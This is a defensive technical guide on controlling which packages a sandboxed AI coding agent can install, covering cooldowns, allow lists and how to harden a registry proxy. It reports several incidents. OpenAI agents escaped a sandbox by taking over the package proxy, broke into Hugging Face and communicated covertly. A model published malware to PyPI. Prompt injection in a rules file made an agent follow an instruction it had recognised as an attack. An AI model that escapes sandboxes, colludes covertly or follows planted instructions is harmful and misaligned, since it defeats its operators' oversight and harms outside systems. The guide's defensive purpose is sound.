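| Lockfile with hashes | Files that differ from the recorded ones | Files that were malicious when recorded | Medium, with work at each update |
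| Private-name reservation | Public packages that imitate internal ones | All other packages | Low, with one list of internal names |
| No install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when a program starts or imports the package | Medium, because some packages need their scripts |
| Dated snapshot | Everything published after the date | Malware from before it, and later fixes | Medium, with regular new dates |

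An allow list is the only one of these that refuses an unknown package by default, and it is also the most likely to stop the agent with the failing test. Approving pandas alone would not be enough, because pip also needs numpy, python-dateutil and six. The company's existing lockfiles are a practical starting point because they already include indirect dependencies.

#### Malware and advisory feeds

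A malware feed can't flag a package until someone reports it, so it would have been little help to anyone who installed the malicious LiteLLM versions before PyPI quarantined them. A waiting period for every new version, described in the next section, covers part of this gap.

An operator can also test packages before anyone reports them as malicious. *Preflight* (2026) describes a system that installs and runs each package in a restricted container. The system records system calls, network traffic and name lookups, and compares the files before and after. It then summarises the results in a short profile of the addresses contacted, sensitive settings read, lasting changes made and programs started. A new version's profile should look much like the previous one's, so a table library that starts reading cloud credentials would stand out. The test might miss malware that waits a week before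 acting or recognises the test environment.

Advisory feeds deal with honest mistakes. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that when agents added or updated a dependency in submitted code changes, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than people did. The proxy can refuse such versions, but a strict rule can interfere with repairs, because an agent that has to upgrade a vulnerable library may first need the old version to run the project's tests. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark for this task, installs each project's dependencies before the agent starts, which would also avoid the conflict.

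#### Lockfiles and hashes

pip has a mode that refuses any file without a recorded hash, and `npm ci` installs strictly from the lockfile. Both protect against a file that changes between one installation and the next. They don't establish that the file was harmless to begin with.

Lockfile hashes also don't limit the agent, because it can edit the lockfile and usually has to when it adds a package such as pandas. An operator who wants hashes to work as a boundary should keep the approved ones at the registry proxy, where the agent can't change them. The project's lockfile is still useful, because everyone who later installs the project gets the files that the agent tested.

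#### Private names

Suppose Acme has an internal package called acme-billing. If pip is configured with two indexes, it normally installs the highest version it finds on either. An outsider could publish acme-billing 99.0 on PyPI, and pip would install it instead of the real one. This attack, called dependency confusion, has worked against Apple and Microsoft. In another case that Bagmar and Saraf cite, a public package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own dependencies, torchtriton, stole SSH keys from people who ran the standard installation.

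The company can fix this with little effort by making the proxy pip's only index and configuring the proxy never to look up names that begin with "acme-" on PyPI. On npm, the company can use a scope, which is a prefix such as @acme/ under which only the owner can publish, but it has to register the scope before someone else does.

#### Install scripts

Settings in npm and pip can prevent install scripts and source builds, but the agent can change those settings. The proxy can enforce these restrictions for Python by listing only wheels. npm's index marks the versions that have an install script, so the proxy can hide those versions unless the operator has approved the package. The packages blocked are usually ones that compile code for the machine or download a program during installation.

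This rule adds less protection in a sandbox than on a developer's laptop, because an install script runs under the same network and file limits as everything else the agent starts, and the agent will run the library soon afterward anyway. The rule matters more if the setup phase has wider access than the agent, as in OpenAI's Codex.

#### Dated snapshots

A snapshot is the registry as it was on a chosen date. The proxy can produce one by listing only the versions that existed then. Reflection AI's network policy, for example, can send package requests to selected snapshots. Two runs that use the same snapshot have the same versions available, which makes failures easier to reproduce. Snapshots also let an old project install libraries from its own period.

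The snapshot's date stays fixed until someone moves it, so the snapshot may contain malware that the registry has since removed. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) advises anyone who runs a copy of PyPI to synchronise it regularly and remove malicious packages promptly. The snapshot also lacks later security fixes, and Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues. A snapshot therefore needs a current deny list and a schedule for moving its date.

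A company like Acme has little reason to omit name reservation and a malware feed, since both cost very little. The case for an allow list is strongest when agents run unattended and read text from strangers, because nobody is there to question an unfamiliar package name.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

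In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The models produced 205,474 different made-up names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest. Every model invented packages at a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result.

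All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could target users of several companies' models. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Another 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

These numbers don't apply directly to agents, because the models Churilov tested had to answer from memory and stronger models have appeared since. An agent that tries to install a package under an invented name usually gets an error from pip and corrects itself, so the harm comes when someone else has registered that name.

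That is common enough to make a simple existence check unreliable. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine and flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented. About half of those were on PyPI, but the classifier flagged them because their details looked suspicious. At least one, which belongs to Mozilla, was not a trap, but the list also includes `skimage` and `pil`, which are easy to confuse with the real packages scikit-image and Pillow.

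The agent with the failing test could request the wrong package without inventing a name. Python's error message gives the import name, which often differs from the package's name on PyPI. Code that needs scikit-learn fails with "No module named 'sklearn'". The obvious response is `pip install sklearn`, but `sklearn` is a deprecated stand-in that people download about 1.7 million times a month. A registry proxy can refuse `sklearn` and point to scikit-learn in its message.

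Someone can also suggest the wrong name on purpose. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) planted such a suggestion in the coding rules file that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. In 16 cases the agent recognised the attack and refused, and in 11 it ignored the suggestion and used the well-known library numpy. In three cases it identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway. An allow list would have blocked the package in those three cases.

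### When a package contains the answer

A genuine, popular package with no malware can still be wrong for a particular task. Zarov and colleagues blocked later versions of the project on the Go registry because those versions could contain the fix the agent was supposed to write.

Blocking GitHub alone would not have kept that code away from the agent. Go programs usually download dependencies through a public module proxy, which serves individual commits as well as official releases. The proxy gives each unreleased commit a pseudo-version, a version number generated from the commit's date and hash. An agent could therefore download the later, repaired source code of its own project as if it were an ordinary dependency.

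It would be fine for an agent at Acme to install a newer release that fixes its bug. In training, an agent that does this learns to look for finished answers, and in a test it gets an inflated score. VulnBump's agents, however, have to upgrade vulnerable libraries, so they need newer versions from the registries. The benchmark leaves the registries open and blocks GitHub and three services that serve copies of GitHub's files. No single list of good and bad packages could be right for both fixing a bug and upgrading libraries.

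The rules may also have to change during a run. Zarov and colleagues give the setup phase its own network policy. Before the agent runs its first command, they switch to the agent's policy and close every connection opened under the old one. For one of their benchmarks, Liu and colleagues provide a dependency proxy during grading, after the agent has finished, so that tests can fetch their dependencies.

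### Dependencies that bypass the registry

A requirements file can point directly to a Git repository, and npm also accepts Git dependencies. Installing a package this way sends no request to the registry proxy, so the proxy's rules do not apply. Acme's egress policy would block the download because it permits only acme/shop on GitHub. Blocking it is safe, but any project with such a dependency then fails to install.

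The operator could add a path rule for that repository, but the rule would also admit anything its owner pushes later. It is usually better for a person to review one commit, build a package from it and publish it on the registry proxy. The agent then installs the package like any other library. An indirect dependency may also point to Git, which the operator might discover only when an installation fails.

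Other packages download some of their files from other sites. VulnBump had to place copies of Gradle, a Java build tool, in its sandboxes in advance because the normal download comes from GitHub, which was blocked. It unblocked GitHub entirely for two projects whose setup needed it. Placing files in advance takes more work per project, but it avoids opening a site with millions of repositories for one download.

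System packages need separate treatment because Linux distributions supply them through their own installers, such as Ubuntu's apt. A Python library may depend on a program or C library installed this way. apt checks a signature on its index, so a proxy can't remove one entry without breaking the signature. An operator can instead block the package file or run a separate mirror with its own signed index. apt also needs root to install packages, which can run scripts as root. For most coding agents, the simplest answer is to install system packages when building the sandbox image and leave apt out of the egress policy.

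Other machines may also install a dependency after the agent has finished. The agent pushes its fix to GitHub, including the line that adds pandas, and colleagues and automated tests will then install pandas when they use the code. If their machines download directly from PyPI, they may get a version that the registry proxy would have refused, so they should use the same proxy.

The proxy has no control over GitHub Actions, the scripts that GitHub runs when code changes. These scripts refer to reusable components by repository and version label, and GitHub's machines download the components, so the sandbox never requests them. In Sharma and colleagues' tests without YUL, both agents wrote outdated labels from memory in all 60 runs on such files, for example version 4 of a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. A person therefore has to check the lines that refer to these components before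 merging the agent's change.

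## Refusing packages that are too new

With a release-age check, Acme's registry proxy refuses every version for its first few days, whether or not a malware feed has flagged it. If a registry published a version at time p and the agent requests it at time t, the proxy admits the version only if

t − p ≥ d

where d is the minimum age the operator has chosen. Developers usually call this a cooldown.

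Suppose d is seven days and the pandas project released version 3.0.6 yesterday. The proxy leaves 3.0.6 out of the index, so pip installs 3.0.5, which came out three weeks ago, and the agent's test passes. The proxy has to check numpy and pandas's other dependencies the same way. When an attacker took over the JavaScript library axios in March 2026, the malicious release brought in a hidden dependency, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*.

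The rule p ≤ t − d is a dated snapshot whose date moves forward with the clock. npm implements it by subtracting the minimum age from the current time and ignoring everything published after that date. If a user has also set a fixed cutoff date, npm applies the earlier of the two. This combination used to cause an error, which owlstronaut's *fix min release age zero* fixed by introducing the current behaviour.

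### The bet on early removal

A minimum-age check prevents the agent from ever installing a malicious version if the registry removes that version by the time it reaches the minimum age. Otherwise, the agent can install it from then until its removal. A seven-day minimum therefore completely blocks a malicious version that is removed after four hours, but one that is removed after five weeks can still be installed for four weeks.

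The operator is betting that T is usually small. In a November 2025 post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, software engineer William Woodruff argued that attackers may take weeks or months to use their access to a project, but that the malicious release typically survives for hours or days. Eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week, and he calculated that a 14-day delay would have stopped nine.

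insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, quotes these figures in order to dispute what they prove, and goes through nine of the cases. Timings from other sources agree with Woodruff's count as far as they go. The attack on chalk lasted about two hours, those on Nx and web3.js about five, Ultralytics one to two days and tj-actions about three, while the xz backdoor took five weeks to come to light. But in a sample of ten, a single case shifts the result by 10 percentage points. At least three of the ten (xz, tj-actions and Kong) also didn't arrive through a registry such as npm or PyPI, so Acme's proxy would never have seen them.

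Santos-Grueiro (2026) provides a larger and more relevant dataset in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, which reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages between 2018 and 2026. In every attack, the attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials, and they published 41 malicious releases in total. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours. The longest known time was 2.5 days, and one release has no known removal time.

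The table shows how many attacks or releases a check would have stopped at four values of d. The figures for 3 and 14 days, and the whole row for 2025–2026, are calculations from the published data.

| Sample | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff, 10 attacks | not given | not given | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) |
| Santos-Grueiro, 41 releases, 2018–2026 | 36 (88%) | 40 (98%) | 40 (98%) | 40 (98%) |
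| The 25 of those releases from 2025–2026 | 21 (84%) | at least 24 (96%) | at least 24 (96%) | at least 24 (96%) |
| Santos-Grueiro, 4,229 npm versions with an advisory within d | 76% | 76–83% | 83% | 83–90% |

All four releases that a one-day check would have missed in 2025–2026 belong to a single attack, on eslint-config-prettier, so the releases aren't independent. Counted by attack, a one-day check would have stopped six of seven in those two years.

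The last row covers a much broader group, malicious versions of established npm packages that GitHub's advisory database has listed since April 2023. The data for this group give the date of the public advisory but not of the removal. Advisories often appear after the registry has acted, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, this row is a better guide to what an ordinary company faces, because people notice malware faster in a famous package than in an obscure one. The shares also depend on which campaigns are in the sample. Among 507 versions of packages whose earlier releases carried stronger proof of origin, only 48% had an advisory within seven days, and most of those 507 versions came from two campaigns.

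daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* gives a less favourable estimate. It reviews 21 well-known incidents and finds that a seven-day minimum age would have blocked 11, limited two and missed eight. Five of the eight misses, including SolarWinds and Log4Shell, weren't malicious registry packages, so no package rule could have caught them. Excluding those five, the rule would have blocked 11 of 16 incidents, or 69%.

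All these samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered. Malware that nobody has found yet has no removal time, so it isn't counted in the percentages, which would be lower if it were.

#### How long to wait

In the reconstructed attacks, extending the delay from one day to three stops four more releases, and extending it to seven stops no others. GitHub chose three days for Dependabot, its tool that proposes dependency updates. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that this gets past most of the dangerous period without holding updates back longer than necessary. GitHub supports the choice with a review of 21 incidents that appears to be daniakash's. That review tested a seven-day delay and found that it would have blocked 11 attacks. By the review's approximate timings, three days would have blocked eight to ten of those.

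Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* calls 12 hours an aggressive lower bound and one week the common recommendation. The first hours after a release are especially important to avoid because automated tools install new releases immediately. Willison cites a count of 46,996 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 46 minutes. PyPI's report puts the exposure at about two and a half hours. A one-day minimum package age would have covered either period.

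A longer wait is more disruptive for packages that change often. If a library has a new release every 30 days, a three-day wait blocks its newest version about 10% of the time, and a seven-day wait blocks it about 23% of the time. The agent then gets the previous version, which is nearly always good enough to make a test pass. Seven days is a reasonable default for an unattended agent like Acme's, because the extra days cause little disruption and leave room for a slow response over a weekend.

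### Settings in the package managers

Most of the popular installers for JavaScript and Python now have this rule built in. They disagree about its name and its unit.

| Tool | Setting | Value for seven days | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 11.10 and later | `min-release-age` | `7` (days) | Off |
| pnpm 10.16 and later | `minimumReleaseAge` | `10080` (minutes) | Off in version 10, one day since version 11 |
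| Yarn 4.10 and later | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | `"7d"` | One day in recent versions |
| Bun 1.3 and later | `minimumReleaseAge` | `604800` (seconds) | Off |
| uv 0.9.17 and later | `exclude-newer` | `"7d"` | Off |
| pip 26.1 and later | `uploaded-prior-to` | `P7D` | Off |

The defaults for npm, pnpm and Yarn come from JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a support note for the company's registry proxy of that name. It lists one day for Yarn, but pkgstats lists three, so an operator should set the value explicitly. The defaults for Bun, uv and pip come from daniakash, who reported them in spring 2026. When pip introduced the setting in January 2026, it accepted only a fixed date, which someone had to keep moving forward. Willison notes that pip 26.1 added relative ages in April, and Pareto Security documents the format, such as `P7D` for seven days.

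Bun and pnpm use the same name for their minimum-age setting, but Bun measures it in seconds and pnpm in minutes. Copying Bun's seven-day value into pnpm sets a minimum age of 420 days, which will be obvious as soon as an installation fails. Copying pnpm's seven-day value into Bun is worse, because it sets a minimum age of 2.8 hours and nothing appears to be wrong.

According to pnpm's documentation, its rule also covers indirect dependencies. But Santos-Grueiro found that under pnpm 11's built-in one-day default, pnpm still installs a version that is too new if no matching version is old enough. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm applies the rule strictly if the user sets the age explicitly, even if they set it to one day.

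#### Why the agent's own setting is only advisory

These settings are in files that a coding agent can edit. JFrog's note lists the opt-outs for its customers. For pnpm and Yarn, the opt-out is one line in the project that sets the age to zero. An agent might make such a change even without an attacker. Suppose the failing test needs a function that first appeared in pandas 3.0.6. pip reports that it can't find the version, the agent traces this to the age setting, and removing the setting looks like part of the repair.

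If the registry proxy applies the same rule, the agent can't get 3.0.6 even by setting its own minimum age to zero. The project setting is a cooperative control and scores 1 on the taxonomy's strength scale, while the proxy's rule scores 2.

The proxy can also cover languages whose installers have no such setting. In spring 2026 daniakash found none in the standard tools for Go, Java and PHP. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) points out that Dependabot's version of the setting covers several of these languages under one configuration. But Dependabot only proposes updates to a project and does not control what an agent installs.

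Some registries may eventually apply the delay themselves. Socket describes a trial in which gem.coop, a Ruby package registry, runs a separate server that hides new releases for 48 hours. A sandbox that could reach only that server would have an enforced two-day delay without needing its own proxy.

A minimum package age set inside the sandbox is still useful alongside the proxy's, because it also covers developers' laptops and automated tests that use the same project files. It's sensible to make it a day longer than the proxy's, because the installer and the proxy may calculate ages slightly differently, and the installer will stop with an error if it picks a version the proxy rejects as too new.

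### Where the publication time comes from

The check is reliable only if p, the publication time, is accurate. npm lists the publication time of every version in a package's full index document. It also offers a shorter document that speeds up installation but omits these times, so the proxy has to request the full one. PyPI records an upload time for each file and includes it in the JSON form of its index, but not in the older HTML form.

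For Python packages, the proxy should check each file's upload time rather than the version's. One release may consist of dozens of files for different machines, and maintainers sometimes add more later. If the proxy used the date of the first file, an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to last year's release, and the proxy would treat the file as a year old. PyPI now limits this attack by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

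Dates inside a package can't be trusted to show how new it is, because the publisher can write anything there. The same is true of the date in a Go pseudo-version, which the commit's author can set.

Some registries, particularly older internal ones, don't supply publication times. pnpm's `minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime` setting skips the age check in this case (Machine Herald, 2026). This may be convenient on a laptop, but in a sandbox a change in the registry's format could then switch the rule off without anyone noticing. The proxy should either refuse a version that has no time, or record when it first saw the version and start counting from then. Counting from the first sighting can make the agent wait too long but never too little, because the proxy can't see a version before it is published.

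### The package of July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package to PyPI during a misconfigured security evaluation and that the package had run on 15 outside systems.

An age check on those systems would have refused the package for its first d days. Any system that tried to install it in that period would have been safe, and if PyPI had removed the package before the period ended, all 15 systems would have been safe. Because the package was new, pip would have had no earlier version to install and would have stopped with an error. That might annoy a developer who wanted the package, but the rule is meant to block unfamiliar packages published within the past week.

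This check would not have stopped the model from publishing from its own sandbox, because the check applies to installs and publishing is an upload. Acme's egress policy would have refused the upload, though, because PyPI is not on its list of allowed destinations.

### Urgent security fixes

A rule that refuses new package versions also refuses new security fixes. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose 24-hour rule hindered an urgent security response. The team solved the problem by exempting the package from the rule.

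The problem can be worse if the proxy also refuses versions with known vulnerabilities. Suppose every pandas version through 3.0.5 has a serious flaw, and 3.0.6, released yesterday, fixes it. The advisory rule refuses the old versions, the age rule refuses the new one, and the agent can't install pandas at all. In *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, Savio makes this deadlock a central argument against cooldowns and prefers to delay releases at a later stage. A later delay could protect a company's customers from a broken release, but it wouldn't protect the sandbox, because the agent runs the library within seconds of downloading it.

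An exemption for security fixes resolves the deadlock. Dependabot already applies its three-day wait only to routine updates, and GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) states that security updates still open immediately.

insanitybit objects that an attacker could exploit such an exemption. Someone who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then report a vulnerability in the previous one, so that everybody hurries to install the "fix". This is a good reason not to grant exemptions automatically on the strength of the publisher's own announcement. At Acme, a person could compare the two versions, or at least check that someone outside the project has confirmed the flaw, before adding an exemption to the proxy's rules:

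```
minimum age     7 days
no upload time  refuse
exempt          acme-*                            # internal packages
exempt          pandas==3.0.6  until 2026-11-15   # reviewed security fix
```

The exemption for pandas covers only one version because a broader exemption can admit a later malicious release. Santos-Grueiro gives an example involving a different pnpm rule, which refuses releases with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. The rule blocked axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release that the maintainers had published by hand. A user who then exempted all axios releases would also have admitted 0.30.4, which came from the attacker.

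An end date keeps old exemptions from piling up. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* describes a time-limited exemption for a recently installed package, so the normal wait still applies to its later releases. Semgrep also exempts internal packages, since they are unlikely to contain malware and colleagues shouldn't have to wait a week for each other's changes. At Acme, this exemption is safe only because the proxy never looks up names beginning with "acme-" on PyPI.

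For the agent with the failing test, most fixes can wait. Its sandbox exists for an hour and accepts no connections from outside, so an attacker has little chance to exploit a flaw in pandas. The version the agent writes into the project's files matters more, since Acme's servers may run it for months, but an ordinary update a week later can replace it with a fixed one.

### If everyone waits

A cooldown only works if someone finds the malware before it ends. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that victims usually find it. People who didn't configure a delay install the release, get hacked and raise the alarm, and the cautious users benefit. If everyone adopted a cooldown, nobody would be left to install new releases first.

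This is partly right. If every user set d to seven days, malware that people notice only when it steals something would go unnoticed for that week, because nobody would have installed it. T would grow by about seven days, and the delay would achieve nothing. insanitybit makes the related point that the removal times in Woodruff's sample come from a period when most targets updated quickly, and that attackers would adapt if targets updated more slowly.

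But security companies scan new releases as they appear, without waiting for victims. PyPI's report on LiteLLM recommends cooldowns to give researchers and PyPI's own administrators time to respond. If a scanner can recognise malware from its code, T is the same however many people install it. None of the samples above records whether each attack was discovered by scanning or through its victims, so the percentages may shrink by an unknown amount as cooldowns spread.

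*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys these settings at the request of Seth Larson, who works on Python's security. Larson wants every tool to support a delay so that people have time to intervene in attacks that would otherwise run at the speed of automated software. Agents add to that speed, because they install packages at any hour and usually take the newest version.

Paterson's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release for inspection before anyone can install it. That would be fairer and would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, but it depends on the registries, whereas an operator can configure a proxy today. A company worried about free riding can contribute by testing new releases in an isolated container during the delay and reporting what it finds.

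### Malware that outlasts the delay

An attacker who knows about the rule can write code that does nothing for two weeks. Datadog expects attackers to do this as cooldowns become common, and adds that malicious code that doesn't run at installation already takes longer to find. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's real maintainer, or a compromised build system. In daniakash's sample, the attack on the npm package event-stream went undetected for about two months. A cooldown long enough to stop it would also have delayed ordinary fixes by two months.

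But waiting gives others time to discover the attack. The code is public the whole time, so a scanner or a curious developer may read it, and the maintainer may notice a release that nobody on the project made. In many of these attacks, the owner of the stolen account would soon have found out. Dormancy therefore suits attackers who have earned a maintainer's role, as in the xz case, better than those with a stolen token.

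The age rule also doesn't block a compromised version that is more than seven days old. If researchers discover malware in a version on day 30, the malware feed has to block it, and the proxy has to delete any copy it has saved. Otherwise the proxy may keep serving a file that PyPI removed weeks ago.

In Git, an old version tag can point to new code. In the tj-actions attack, the attacker moved existing version tags on GitHub to a malicious commit, so users who had requested the same version for months received different code. npm and PyPI don't let anyone replace a published file under the same version, but for code that comes from Git, the operator has to record the exact commit rather than rely on the tag's age.

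## When a permitted service becomes the way out

Acme can enforce its package rules only while it controls the registry proxy. The proxy accepts requests from the sandbox, and like any server, it may have a flaw that lets a client take it over. An agent that exploited such a flaw could use the proxy's network access, which is usually much broader than the sandbox's.

A sandbox's reach is everything it could contact, including through any permitted service that came under its control. In this small example, an arrow means "can open connections to":

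```
sandbox ──> registry proxy ──> the registries
                           ──> the rest of the internet
                           ──> login server ──> payroll system
```

The graph omits the model's API and GitHub, because other companies run them and Acme can't change what they connect to.

The agent's reach includes every service that the sandbox can contact directly. If the agent controls one of those services, its reach also includes everything that service can contact, and the same rule applies to each service added this way.

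| Services under the agent's control | Reach |
|---|---|
| None | The registry proxy |
| Registry proxy | The registry proxy, the whole internet and the login server |
| Registry proxy and login server | All of these and the payroll system |

The sandbox's firewall rules are the same in all three rows, so an operator who checks only those rules will miss the difference. Nobody knows in advance which services have flaws, so the safest assumption is that the agent could take over any service Acme runs for it.

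Taking over a permitted service differs from leaking data through one that works as designed. If the agent commits a password to acme/shop, the password may leak, but the sandbox still can't contact any new server. Path rules and keeping fewer secrets in the sandbox limit such leaks, but they don't limit what the agent gains from a takeover, which depends on what the service can connect to.

Some permitted services extend an agent's reach even when they work as designed. If Acme gave the sandbox a tool that fetches any web page on request, the agent could use it to reach any website, including sites the firewall blocks.

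### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation took over the package proxy, the only service they were permitted to use. They reached the internet through it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and announced strict controls on its infrastructure that would slow its research somewhat. It also reported the flaws to the proxy's vendor, JFrog.

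OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had permitted the proxy so that models could install packages, and that the proxy had internet access so that it could download them. The agent with the failing test needs a registry proxy for the same reason, so Acme has to make the same design decisions.

### Hardening the registry proxy

#### Where the proxy can connect

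The change that reduces reach most is to limit the proxy's own egress. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends restricting it to the registries that the proxy serves. Acme uses only PyPI and npm, so three hostnames are enough:

```
# Outer filter, between the registry proxy and the internet
allow  CONNECT  pypi.org:443
allow  CONNECT  files.pythonhosted.org:443
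allow  CONNECT  registry.npmjs.org:443
deny   *        *
```

This filter has to run on a different machine from the registry proxy, because an agent that took over the proxy might be able to change any setting on the proxy's machine. It should also be different software, so that one flaw doesn't compromise both. A filter that only compares hostnames can be short enough to check by reading its code, unlike a full registry product.

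The list excludes PyPI uploads, which go to a separate hostname, but npm accepts new packages at the same hostname it uses for downloads. Anyone who controlled the proxy and had an npm login token could still publish stolen data there as a package. Acme can prevent this by having the outer filter decrypt the traffic and permit only GET requests.

The proxy's internal connections need the same attention. In the example, the proxy contacts the login server to check employees' passwords. A proxy that serves only sandboxes has no employees to log in, so Acme can remove that connection. The payroll system then can't be reached from the proxy either.

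#### What sandboxes can request

A registry product typically has user accounts, settings and an administration interface as well as downloads. GitLab points out that a build client only downloads files, and recommends blocking the administrative, configuration and token-renewal routes. Acme's egress policy currently permits GET requests to any path on packages.acme.example. That is too broad, because administrative functions may answer GET requests as well. Narrower rules would permit only the download paths:

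```
allow  GET  packages.acme.example  /simple/**   # Python index
allow  GET  packages.acme.example  /files/**    # Python packages
allow  GET  packages.acme.example  /npm/**      # npm index and packages
deny   *    packages.acme.example  /**
```

To apply these rules, the policy point has to decrypt traffic to the registry proxy. Decryption adds little to the package rules, but it lets a separate component block a dangerous request before the request reaches code that might have a flaw. One harmless feature, npm's check for known vulnerabilities, stops working because it sends the registry a list of packages in a POST request during installation. Acme should turn that check off in the sandbox.

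Acme should also disable package formats it doesn't use. The proxy needs separate code to process each format, and a flaw in the code for Ruby packages could matter even if no project at Acme uses Ruby.

Each sandbox should have its own read-only credential for the proxy that expires when the run ends. Acme can then see in the logs which sandbox made a request, and can cut off that sandbox alone. The policy point can inject the credential, as with a GitHub token.

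A read-only credential doesn't help if a flaw lets the agent gain wider permissions, so the proxy itself should have as few permissions as possible. It needs to read Acme's internal packages but not publish them, and the account that publishes them should be on another server. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a similar change, reducing standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when nobody is using them.

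#### Keeping sandboxes apart

Two sandboxes that can't contact each other directly may still communicate through a service they share. In the July incident, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents exchanged information through the package proxy. One agent's discovery could then help all the others, so the boundary had to withstand their combined efforts.

The basic rule is that no sandbox may write to storage that another sandbox can read. For a registry proxy, this means refusing uploads and hiding anything that clients can influence, such as download counts.

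A cache is harder to separate because every download may change it. If one sandbox requests a rare package, the next sandbox to request it gets it faster, and that difference in speed can carry information. This is one of Lampson's covert channels. It carries very little data, and Acme can reasonably ignore it for ordinary coding work. An operator who needs strict separation can fill the cache in advance or give each group of sandboxes its own cache.

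Separating agents on the network does not always stop them from communicating. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that OpenAI assigned to test its defences found a way to communicate through shared hardware. In response, OpenAI added checks for attempted collaboration to its monitoring.

The proxy's other clients are also at risk. An agent that controlled the proxy could alter the packages served from it, and if Acme's developers installed from the same server, the altered code would run on their laptops. Hashes in a project's lockfile would expose changes to packages that someone had already installed, but not to new packages. Acme's developers and automated tests should therefore follow the same package rules as the agents but download from a separate server that no sandbox can contact.

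#### Patches and alerts

GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it faced the internet. Companies often patch internal servers slowly because only employees can reach them. The registry proxy also receives requests from agents, and from whatever packages the agents install, so Acme should patch it as quickly as a public website. Its security updates shouldn't be subject to the seven-day wait that applies to a new version of pandas. Fast patching shortens the time a known flaw stays open, but can't fix one nobody has reported.

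Alerts can help with unknown flaws because a package proxy's normal traffic is so repetitive. GitLab describes short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed, and suggests alerts for four departures from this pattern:

- connections that stay open;
- large amounts of data moving outward;
- a series of requests for packages that don't exist;
- any call to an administrative route.

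The third will cause false alarms with agents because models get package names wrong, so it needs a threshold. The fourth doesn't need one, because neither pip nor npm needs to call an administrative route during an installation. A single call is enough to stop that sandbox automatically and have a person look at it.

### Live proxy, mirror or offline image

How a package service gets its packages also affects what can be reached through it. A live caching proxy downloads a package when a sandbox first requests it and keeps a copy, so it needs a route to the registries while it is serving sandboxes.

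A mirror can do without one if a separate program, the fetcher, fills it:

1. The operator gives the fetcher a list of packages.
2. The fetcher downloads new versions from the registries on a schedule and applies the package rules.
3. It saves the accepted files in storage that the mirror can read but not change.
4. The mirror serves those files to the sandboxes and has no outbound route of its own.

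An agent that took over this mirror would gain access only to files it could have downloaded anyway. But the fetcher must not take instructions from the mirror. If the fetcher automatically downloaded any package requested from a sandbox, the agent would again influence a connection to the outside. Requests for missing packages should go to a person instead.

The third arrangement uses an image, a saved copy of a whole sandbox, that already contains every package the task needs. The sandbox then has no network. The program that runs the model in a loop has to be outside the sandbox so it can contact the model's API, and it sends commands in. Another outside program collects the finished fix and pushes it to GitHub. Both programs still process data from the sandbox, so they need the same care as any other helper outside it.

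| Arrangement | Reach after a takeover of the package service | Freshness | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live caching proxy | The permitted registries, or the whole internet if nobody restricted its egress | New versions are available as soon as the package rules permit | Patches, alerts and a short list of registries |
| Mirror with a separate fetcher | The mirror itself | New versions arrive with the next scheduled download | A list of packages, the fetcher and requests for additions, as well as patches |
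| Prebuilt image | No package service to take over | Versions date from the last build | A new image whenever dependencies change |

The mirror's delay matters less because Acme already refuses versions less than seven days old. If the fetcher runs once a day, a new version of pandas reaches the sandbox when it is seven to eight days old, at most one day later than through the live proxy. If Acme rebuilds an image weekly, new versions are seven to 14 days old when they first appear in it. For an urgent security fix, someone can run the fetcher or rebuild the image by hand. A mirror can also serve a dated snapshot, which changes the versions it offers but not its reach.

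The larger drawback of the mirror and the image is their limited coverage. If the failing test needs an obscure library that nobody put on the list, only the live proxy can supply it immediately.

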